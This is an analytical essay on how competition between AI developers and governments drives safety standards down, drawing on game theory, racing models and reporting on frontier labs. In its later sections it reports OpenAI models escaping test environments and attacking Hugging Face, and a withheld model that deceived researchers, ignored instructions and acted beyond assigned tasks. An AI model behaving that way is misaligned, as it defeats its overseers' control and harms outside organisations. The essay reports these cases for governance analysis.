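# The lowest common denominator problem: how competition weakens common standards for advanced AI, and how institutions might counter it

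## What a lowest common denominator outcome is, and why rational actors reach one

In AI governance, a lowest common denominator outcome is a common standard at or near the level of the least willing or least careful participant, when most participants would prefer a higher one. The standard may be a law, a treaty, an industry code, or just the usual level of care. The participants are chiefly frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are at or near the most capable of the day, and the governments with authority over them. Together they decide matters such as how thoroughly to test a model before release, how well to guard it against theft, and when to hold it back.

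Four processes can produce a lowest common denominator outcome. Firms racing each other trim their safety work to avoid losing ground to rivals. Governments competing with each other keep their rules light so that companies and investment do not go elsewhere. With weakest-link risk, the least careful actor sets the overall level of danger, whatever the others do. And where an agreement needs everyone's consent, the party that wants the least can limit the terms to what it will accept.

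*The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, described the resulting gap between words and conduct. Large AI companies were calling for regulation while the industry cut or sidelined safety teams, and most governments worried more about regulating too much than too little. Hypocrisy may explain some of this, but actors who sincerely want a higher standard can also fail to reach it if they face a collective action problem, where each actor's own best choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice they could have made.

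### Public goods and free riding

Economists call a good public when people can't feasibly be kept from enjoying it once it exists, and when one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Street lighting, clean air and national defence are the usual examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* lists eight features that different writers emphasise, most of them versions of these two. The difficulty of excluding people matters most here because it allows free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or spending without contributing.

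*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies the idea to AI. A developer pays for its own safety measures, but much of the benefit, a lower chance of an accident that hurts everyone, goes to rivals and the public. Markets may therefore supply too little safety, and states can free ride on one another in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, adds that the shortfall persists even when all parties recognise the collective benefit.

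Not all safety work fits this description. A company whose product fails its customers tends to lose them, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists market forces, regulation and liability among the mechanisms that already push developers to invest in product safety. The public-good argument is strongest for harms that fall on people who are not customers, or that are too large for any firm to compensate. Unlike street lighting, safety work can also be risky to share. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures advance AI capabilities too, so sharing them may spread risky abilities.

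A free rider problem can exist without a visible free rider. If no developer pays for a safeguard, nobody is benefiting from anyone else's effort, and an observer looking for a cheat will find only a low standard that every developer meets.

### Olson's argument about groups

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree on both the goal and the method. Social scientists had long assumed that they would tend to. Olson began with a competitive industry, where every firm would gain from a higher price, but each is too small to affect the price and so sells as much as it profitably can, and the price falls. The same firms have trouble organizing to lobby for a tariff, since a firm that pays no dues gets the tariff anyway. Olson's most telling example was that no major state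 in modern history had been able to support itself on voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism.

Let V be the group's total gain from the good, C the cost of providing it, and F one member's share of the gain. That member has reason to provide the good alone only if F × V exceeds C. As a group grows, F usually shrinks, so each member has less reason to act and any small subset of members is less likely to find the effort worthwhile. The costs of organising also rise. Olson therefore concludes that large groups fall further short of their common interest than small ones, and that very large groups will normally provide nothing unless their members have some incentive besides the good itself.

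A selective incentive rewards or punishes each member of a group according to whether that member has contributed. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment. Professional associations offer their members publications, referrals and insurance. An AI equivalent would be a government contract open only to developers that have adopted a given safeguard.

Olson classified groups by how much their members gain from a collective good and whether they notice each other's contributions, as well as by size. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice who is contributing. Whether they get the good depends on how they bargain. In a "latent" group, one member's contribution makes no perceptible difference to anyone else, so nobody has a reason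 to contribute or to react when others do not.

Frontier developers most resemble an intermediate group, because they are few and watch one another. This is only slightly more hopeful than the usual summary of Olson, because he thought the outcome in such groups was indeterminate. The public that bears the risk is clearly a latent group. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *Collective Action*, noted that no major country has an organisation that works mainly for consumers and has most of them as members, and that the same is true of taxpayers. A handful of companies can therefore organise to influence a standard much more easily than the millions of people it is meant to protect.

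In a small group, the member with the most at stake provides as much of the collective good as suits it, and the others, who already benefit from that amount, add little or nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might act as a privileged group on AI safety, setting standards in their own interest that benefit everyone. They also warn that these powers could contribute to a race if they act without coordinating.

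### Ten developers and one safeguard

In a hypothetical example, ten developers can each adopt a safeguard. Each adoption lowers the adopter's payoff by 4 and raises every developer's payoff, including the adopter's, by 1.5. If k developers adopt the safeguard, each adopter's net payoff is 1.5k − 4 and each other developer's is 1.5k.

| Developers adopting | Each adopter's payoff | Each non-adopter's payoff | Total for all ten |
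|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 33 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 99 |
| 10 | 11 | – | 110 |

A developer that adopts alone loses 2.5. If all ten adopt, each gains 11, but any one of them could then drop out, save the 4, forgo only 1.5, and finish with 13.5. Staying out leaves a developer 2.5 better off however many others adopt. All ten can work this out, and if each follows its own interest, none adopts and each gains nothing (the top row), although each could have gained 11.

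Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) ranks the four payoffs from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (13.5 in the example here), the reward for joint cooperation (11), the punishment for joint defection (0) and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (−2.5). The example also passes the entry's strict test for dilemmas with many players: each adoption makes every other developer better off, a developer always does better by staying out than by adopting, and each adoption raises the total payoff (by 11).

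Olson's condition leads to the same result. One safeguard is worth 15 to the group but only 1.5 to each of its ten members, less than the 4 a developer gives up by adopting it. If the same 15 were split among only three developers, each would receive 5 and would adopt the safeguard without any agreement. Group size has this effect only when a fixed total is split among the members. If a safeguard brings 1.5 to every developer however many there are, a developer gains exactly as much by dropping out in an industry of a hundred as in an industry of ten. Larger numbers then make cooperation harder because defectors are harder to notice and agreements are harder to organise. Inequality between members can help. If the safeguard were worth 5 to one large developer, that developer would adopt it unprompted and bear the burden alone, while its nine rivals would free-ride.

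Suppose now that a regulator fines every non-adopter 3. Adopting then beats staying out by 0.5 in every row of the table, so the dilemma is gone. The fine is a selective incentive, but somebody has to find out who has not adopted and collect it from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of solution as exchanging one free rider problem for a more tolerable one. The regulator does not always have to be a state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that managed shared natural resources through their own monitoring and sanctions.

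### When assurance is enough

The incentives change if the safeguard protects nobody until all ten developers have it, as might happen if any one unprotected system gave an attacker a way into the rest. Universal adoption still leaves each developer with 11, but a developer that drops out now ends the benefit for everyone, including itself, and finishes with 0 instead of 13.5. It therefore has no reason to leave. But if it expects even one of the others to stay out, it would lose 4 by adopting and gain nothing.

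This is an assurance game, in which each actor prefers to cooperate only if it expects the others to. The stag hunt is a common version. According to Wikipedia's *Stag hunt*, an assurance game has two outcomes from which no player gains by changing its choice alone, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has only the second. Interests align still more closely in a pure coordination problem, where the parties only need to settle on the same thing. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) gives the development of common AI platforms as an example and contrasts it with competitive races.

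The two games therefore need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that knew its nine rivals would adopt would still gain 2.5 by staying out, so better information about them would not change its choice, and somebody has to change the payoffs. In the assurance game, the payoffs already favour cooperation, but each developer lacks credible information about the others.

"Credible" can be a demanding condition, because one rival with a doubtful record can be enough to deter the other nine from adopting. With the figures above, adopting is worthwhile if the chance that all nine others adopt is greater than 4 in 15, or about 27 per cent. If the nine decide independently, a developer needs to be about 86 per cent confident in each of them to reach that threshold. At 80 per cent each, the chance that all nine adopt is only 13 per cent.

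According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt. The reverse is not true, so mistaking a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma is the less serious error. Penalties in a stag hunt are at worst a waste of resources. But if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, transparency alone may only let each of them see the others stop cooperating.

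It is harder to say which game AI developers are playing. The same work treated it as an open question whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem, and how bad one would be. It also noted that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. Suppose the ten developers face the same choice every year, and the other nine would abandon the safeguard after a single defection. A developer that defects gets 13.5 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps the safeguard gets 11 every year. Most developers that cared about the future would keep it. This depends on rivals being able to see the defection, and on developers expecting future rounds to matter. A company that believed one decisive lead would end the contest would have little reason to care about next year's 11.

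The same ambiguity arises between states. In a security dilemma, the measures one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they arm too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this situation both as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side wants to arm whatever the other does, and as a stag hunt, in which a state prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the others. An outsider who sees only that both sides are arming cannot tell which of the two games they are in.

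People also do not always choose the option with the highest material payoff. *The Tragedy of Productivity* recounts a review of experiments by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who concluded that people cooperate more readily if they understand the dilemma and have reason to trust the others to do their part. Many subjects seem willing to contribute as long as nobody takes advantage of them. For them, trust matters even when defecting would earn them more money. It is doubtful that trust matters as much to a company answerable to its investors, and experiments on individuals cannot settle the question.

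### When a low standard is a failure

A low standard is a failure only if the parties, or the public bearing the risk, would be better off with a higher one. If the safeguard in the example cost 16 instead of 4, universal adoption would leave each developer worse off by 1. The developers would not adopt it, and they would be right not to if only their own interests counted.

Suppose that each adoption also spares the public a harm worth 3. If all ten developers adopt the higher standard, they lose 10 in total and the public gains 30. The low standard then suits every developer but still fails the test. An agreement among the companies won't fix this, because none of them wants the higher standard, so somebody acting for the public has to require it. Olson noted in a footnote that what is a public good to one group can be harmful to society as a whole.

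Formal models of AI races draw a similar line. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) considers developers who can skip safety precautions to move faster, at the risk of a disaster or setback. If skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the result depends on the size of that risk:

- Above 78 per cent, developers do best collectively by being safe, and safe conduct becomes the norm.
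- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would still do best by being safe, but imitation of whoever is ahead leads them all to cut corners.
- Below 33 per cent, the faster course is both what they choose and what serves them best.

Only the middle range is a failure. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses the same three ranges and warns that rules suited to the middle range could hold back useful work in the lowest. But both models measure the collective outcome by the developers' payoffs. If a risk falls mainly on outsiders, corner-cutting could be a failure well below the 33 per cent line.

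There are good reasons to think a particular higher standard would be a mistake. One is that it may be premature. Just Security cites David Collingridge's observation that a technology is easy to control early on, when too little is known about its harms to justify slowing it, and hard to control by the time those harms are apparent. This is a reason not to fix detailed rules too soon, but also a reason not to wait, and Collingridge himself favoured keeping decisions flexible or reversible. A higher standard may also harm people who had no part in setting it. Blomquist and colleagues caution that safety requirements should not unduly constrain the use of AI to fight poverty.

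The standard may instead serve the companies that wrote it. In Just Security's judgement, large developers ask for regulation at least partly in the hope of raising their competitors' costs. Olson quotes Adam Smith's early version of this suspicion, that when people of the same trade meet, "the conversation ends in a conspiracy against the public". Companies can solve their collective action problem and still harm the public, as a price-fixing cartel does.

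Even where some restraint is worthwhile, maximum restraint may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a common pasture, which is ruined if too many cattle graze on it but wasted if none do. Anyone who calls a low AI standard a failure therefore has to say which higher standard would be better, and for whom. Industry statements of support are weak evidence on either question, because a developer loses little by praising a strict rule it never expects to face.

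## Racing between firms: how competition lowers spending on safety

In the ten-developer example, adopting a safeguard cost each developer 4, whatever its rivals did. In practice, much of the cost depends on rivals. Testing a model takes weeks of staff time and computing power, and the delay matters more if a competitor can use it to get ahead. Researchers use formal models of AI races to try to work out how much safety a developer gives up under that pressure. In these models, rivalry can lead developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The results differ on whether more rivals make matters worse and whether rivals should know how far along the others are.

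### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c (its skill at building AI), and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities, because those teams never finish.

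Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. If e is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up has two options:

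- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, so this option is worth s × (1 − e) to the runner-up.
- It can undercut the leader. To finish first it has to make up the gap D, so its own safety must be slightly below s − D. It then wins, and the option is worth about s − D.

The runner-up gains by undercutting the leader if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore does best by choosing the highest safety level that won't be undercut, which is D/e, or full safety if D is at least as large as e. Choosing less would make its own project riskier without any benefit, since it would win anyway. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

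With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 0.6. The runner-up gets a payoff of 0.2 whether it stands aside or undercuts. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up would get 0.3 by standing aside and about 0.4 by undercutting, so it would undercut.

In this model, skill affects safety only through the size of the lead. Two brilliant teams that are exactly level take no precautions, and disaster is certain. When enmity (e) is 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes every precaution. Lower enmity helps as much as a longer lead. If e fell from 0.5 to 0.25, a lead of 0.2 would support a safety level of 0.8.

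The 0.6 figure assumes one winner and one decision, whereas frontier developers release a series of models and can change course between releases, so it is not a forecast for any real company. The more useful finding is that safety falls when the lead is narrower or the rival is more hostile.

### How much rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the danger before anyone's capability is settled, treating each team's capability as a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill counts for more in the race and skimping on precautions for less. Putting µ = 1 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

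| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every column. When capabilities are public, this happens because the best two of five teams tend to be closer together than two teams alone, with an average gap of a sixth instead of a third. The pattern does not hold at higher values of µ when each team knows only its own capability, because only the weaker teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

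In the model, teams are safest when they don't know how capable any team is, including their own. A team without this information sets its precautions for an average race, while a team that sees a rival just behind it cuts them. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising and called it an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from knowing something true.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and finds that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can work in private for some time before it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes racing ahead more tempting. The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't respond to each other. Frontier developers choose repeatedly and watch one another, which is closer to Fudenberg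 and Koh's assumption, so it would be a mistake to conclude from Armstrong's model that they should keep their progress secret.

### Speed, safety and the number of firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the political economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how competing firms split limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" (the paper's term) but delays the arrival of AGI. The firms believe that being first is enormously valuable.

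Their main result is that splitting the same total resources among more firms leads each firm to put a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in doom once it arrives.

They also identify a critical number of firms. Each firm expects to gain from AGI when there are fewer firms than this, but when there are more, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers teach, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

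In a hypothetical example, a firm that stays out of the race expects to lose 40 from the danger its rivals create. If it joins, the danger rises and its expected loss becomes 45, but it gains a chance at the prize, and that chance is worth 10. The firm races because that leaves it at −35 rather than −40, even though it would have been at 0 if nobody had raced.

Several things would weaken or reverse the result. Mergers would reduce the number of firms, a smaller prize for being first would weaken the incentive to rush, and a cautious, publicly funded project could give private firms reason to slow down. Larger resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, since each firm can spend on both speed and safety, but more dangerous if it is above. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few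 firms.

The result about the number of competitors is less secure than it looks, because one of the three economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the player more competitive, but a catastrophe follows if the least restricted technology passes an unknown threshold. A lone developer is safer than two rivals, but two rivals are more dangerous than three or ten if the players want the prize less than they fear the catastrophe. This is because a slightly looser restriction is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. With N players, the gain in the chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.09 for ten.

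The two models differ in what firms give up by showing restraint. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, adding firms spreads a fixed pool of resources more thinly. In Polborn's, a player who shows restraint loses only strength in the contest. It is not obvious which model is closer to the AI industry, where developers draw on large outside investment but also compete for the same chips. A regulator considering a merger between frontier developers should not rely on either result alone.

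### How much one firm's restraint achieves

According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer course should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may be better off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates the period between the automation of machine-learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the simulation, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would extend it to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, however, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

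In the baseline of Gan's simulation, each lab uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research. Requiring every lab to use 25 per cent would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent, a much smaller reduction than the common rule on speed would bring. More safety research helps, but it has only about 18 months to produce results.

Gan tried to separate two reasons that labs race: they bear only part of the damage they risk, and they want to beat their rivals. A lab that ignored its rivals would accept a month's delay to cut cumulative hazard (roughly the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.0075. At racing speed, a month's delay would cut it by 0.083, but the labs still refuse to wait, so the desire to beat rivals must explain the difference.

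Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose the assumed speed. The figures therefore don't show that competition causes real labs to race. They show that if labs are moving that fast and the danger is that great, shared risk alone doesn't explain their speed well. If the probability of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the excess risk on average, down from 65 per cent.

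An unexpected remedy in the model is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan accepts that real open releases are different because they come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals.

Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms would slow down without a rule requiring it. In their model of two firms, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the firms are in danger whenever the leader's capabilities get ahead of it. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, so the firms are in something like an assurance game.

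This seems to conflict with the finding that firms may race even when the expected value of racing is negative. The difference probably lies in how much one firm can reduce the danger. In a two-firm race, the danger begins to fall when the leader pauses, whereas a firm that leaves a crowded race removes only a small part of the danger and gives up its chance at the prize. Fear of disaster is therefore more likely to restrain two front-runners than a large group of developers at about the same level.

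### When safer technology fails to reduce risk

Making the technology itself safer can fail as an alternative to precautions that slow developers down, as *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) explains. Its model has two states, but the same reasoning applies to firms. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both sides.

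Making that version safer reduces the danger of each use, but it may also lead a state that had been holding it back to use it. Stafford and colleagues call this second effect risk compensation, much as a driver may go faster after fitting better brakes.

In one of their numerical examples, enmity is low, at 0.3, and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses it. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both always use it. Engineers who cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make the race more dangerous overall. Once both states are always using the most powerful version, they can't become more reckless, so further improvements reduce the total risk. Hostile states reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help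 between enemies than between mild rivals.

Stafford and colleagues also qualify the idea that a close race is the most dangerous kind. When enmity is high, a fairly capable laggard may gamble on an unsafe technology because it has no other way to win, but it becomes more careful if it catches up. In Armstrong's model, the runner-up never gets to take that gamble because the leader always lowers its own safety enough to prevent it.

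AI developers might respond to a better safeguard by releasing a more capable model, leaving the danger no lower. This risk is an argument for tying safety research to limits on what developers may deploy, not for abandoning the research. Stafford and colleagues derived the effect from theory, and how large it is among AI companies is an empirical question.

### When competition rewards safety

All of these models assume that putting more effort into safety makes a company less likely to win the race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which three researchers at OpenAI wrote in 2019, describes the conditions under which safety would not be a disadvantage. If customers can judge how safe a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. Accidents also damage a company's reputation and invite lawsuits and regulation. With well-informed buyers and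 well-functioning markets, companies would spend as much on product safety as society would want. Where buyers lack information, liability law and safety regulation are meant to raise spending to that level.

The three researchers thought these incentives were weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model themselves, just as airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software. The incentives to prevent harm are weaker still when the people harmed are not customers, unless the law makes the company liable.

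It is unclear how much being first is worth. A company that arrives later can copy the front-runner's research, and it knows more about customers and regulation. If those advantages are large, firms have less reason to rush and may even wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competition can make firms deploy AI prematurely, but can also make them hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. Premature deployment is more likely when the first firm to market has an advantage and when the firms' technologies are similar.

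If a race does develop, the 2019 researchers identified five factors that make cooperation likelier:

- **High trust:** developers are confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** everyone gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- **Low exposure:** a developer that cooperates alone loses little.
- **Low advantage:** a developer gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- **Shared downside:** everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates.

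Four of these correspond to payoffs in the ten-developer example. Shared upside would be greater if joint adoption gave each developer more than 11, and exposure would be lower if a developer that adopted alone lost less than 2.5. The advantage of defecting would be lower if a lone defector gained less than 13.5. The downside would be greater if joint failure left every developer with −20 instead of 0. Trust instead concerns what each developer expects the others to do.

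### Which of these conditions hold now

Frontier developers probably come closest to meeting the condition of a shared downside. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors, in a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic thereby acknowledged a danger that would extend beyond its own customers. The shared upside is also plausible, since developers would still have valuable products to sell in a slower race.

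Low exposure and low advantage are much more doubtful. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At those valuations, even a small change in the chance of leading the market is worth a great deal. The pace of releases is harder to interpret. Gangwar (2026) recounts in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models within September 2026. Frequent launches suggest that developers value speed, but if a lead lasts only weeks, being first may be worth less than they think.

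AI companies have little trust in one another. Basu describes the industry as fractured over safety. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so a developer cannot easily tell whether a rival is keeping its promise of restraint.

Customers' interest in safety may depend on what they are buying. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that users may demand more or less safety depending on a firm's commercial strategy. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts has an immediate reason to care whether the agent follows instructions, but much less reason to pay for protection against a worldwide disaster, because it can free-ride on what others spend.

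The effect of liability on AI firms is still largely a matter of prediction. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and other organisations. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, expected any lawsuit over such incidents to bring heavy punitive damages. Such damages would make haste more expensive, but only for harms with an identifiable victim and a defendant able to pay. Federal regulation was adding little pressure. In the White House accord of September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit speed.

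Competition may therefore reward firms for protecting against failures that customers can see, such as an agent deleting their files. But the conditions needed for it to reward protection against rare harms that fall on many people are mostly missing.

### Evidence of haste, and what it shows

Competition caused a cut in testing only if the developer would have tested for longer without rivals. Few public documents show whether it would have. Even a company with no rivals would have release dates, and pressure to meet a deadline can also come from customers, investors or a manager who underestimates the danger.

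The clearest evidence that a rival can affect a company's release schedule comes from a January 2025 post on X by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The post does not show that OpenAI gave up any testing to do so, since a company can also release a finished model sooner than planned.

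Three months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, when they had previously had months. People familiar with the process said the tests had become less thorough, and the newspaper linked the change to pressure to keep a competitive edge. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient evaluation, including automated tests. Both explanations could be partly true, but while automation can explain shorter tests, it does not explain the complaint that testers lacked the time and resources to do the job properly.

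In September 2026 the New York Times reported on internal OpenAI emails that its journalists had seen. The article also appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees had warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the passage Marcus reproduces, the employees said OpenAI then introduced no additional security protocols. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

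This is strong evidence that a release schedule took priority over a specific safety concern, but weaker evidence about competition, because the reported reply was about a deadline, not a rival. It also does not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attacks, although the warning was about the same stage of work in which the models later escaped.

Some outsiders and former staff have linked OpenAI's safety and security problems to competition or speed, though only as a matter of opinion. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, said that OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a fast-growing lab more intent on beating competitors than on protecting its infrastructure. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang, 2026) includes his remark in a Chinese summary of the New York Times article. *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time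 for trial and error is over'* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that a safety employee who had recently resigned from OpenAI blamed a fast-paced culture for raising the risk of failures. Both comments are consistent with the racing models, but they would also be consistent with a company whose managers simply liked to move fast.

Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder. Some of the pressure from shareholders would come from competition, since they compare a company with its rivals, but some would exist in any business that has promised growth.

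The best evidence against an unrestrained race came the day before the New York Times article, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, writes that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they set. By withholding it, OpenAI gave up what promised to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

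In the most extreme version of Armstrong's race, where a rival is exactly level, a developer would have released GPT-6.1 Astra despite its faults. OpenAI's decision to hold it back better fits the counter-case, in which a company expects an unsafe product to drive away customers and damage its reputation. Users would have noticed the faults, and the company was already under scrutiny because of the earlier attacks. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so holding back its successor cost less than it would have if the company had nothing else to sell. However, customers could not see the monitoring problem raised by the two employees until after the models escaped.

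## When the least careful developer sets the risk, and promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI kept one unsafe model off the market when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but this might have done little to protect the public if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model. Leading developers have used this reasoning to make some of their safety promises conditional on what rivals do. Whether this reasoning is sound depends on how different developers' safety efforts combine.

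### Sum, best shot and weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, described three ways individual efforts can produce a collective good. In the ordinary case, summation, the total effort counts, as when several factories cut the smoke they put into the same air. In a best-shot case, only the largest effort counts. If several batteries fire at a missile headed for a city, a single hit is enough to save the city. In a weakest-link case, only the smallest effort counts. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each family builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so building any other section higher than that adds no protection.

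Suppose three developers put efforts of 8, 6 and 2 into safety. Protection is 16 if it equals the sum of their efforts, 8 if it equals the largest effort (best shot), and 2 if it equals the smallest (weakest link). If the most careful developer then cuts its effort from 8 to 4, protection falls to 12 under summation and 6 under best shot, but stays at 2 under weakest link. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards therefore has an interest in calling a risk a weakest-link risk.

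The label fits best when a developer releases a dangerous model openly. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Once the weights are public, other developers cannot undo the release, however careful they are. The least careful developer sets the risk only among those whose models are capable enough to be dangerous.

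Theft is less clear-cut because it is a matter of chance. Suppose five developers hold equally dangerous models. Four of them each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their weights in a given year, the fifth has a 50 per cent chance, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 67 per cent. If the fifth developer became as secure as the others, that chance would fall to 41 per cent. If instead one of the careful four cut its own risk from 10 per cent to 1, it would fall only to 64 per cent. Most of the possible reduction in risk comes from improving the weakest developer's security, but extra spending by a careful developer still helps a little.

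How far the least careful developer sets the risk of misuse depends largely on the attacker. A well-funded group can compare models and pick the one whose safeguards are easiest to get round, so the risk from such groups depends on the least protected capable model. A less determined person may try the assistant already on their phone and give up when it refuses. Against people like this, each developer's safeguards prevent harm among its own users, so every developer that adds them reduces the total harm.

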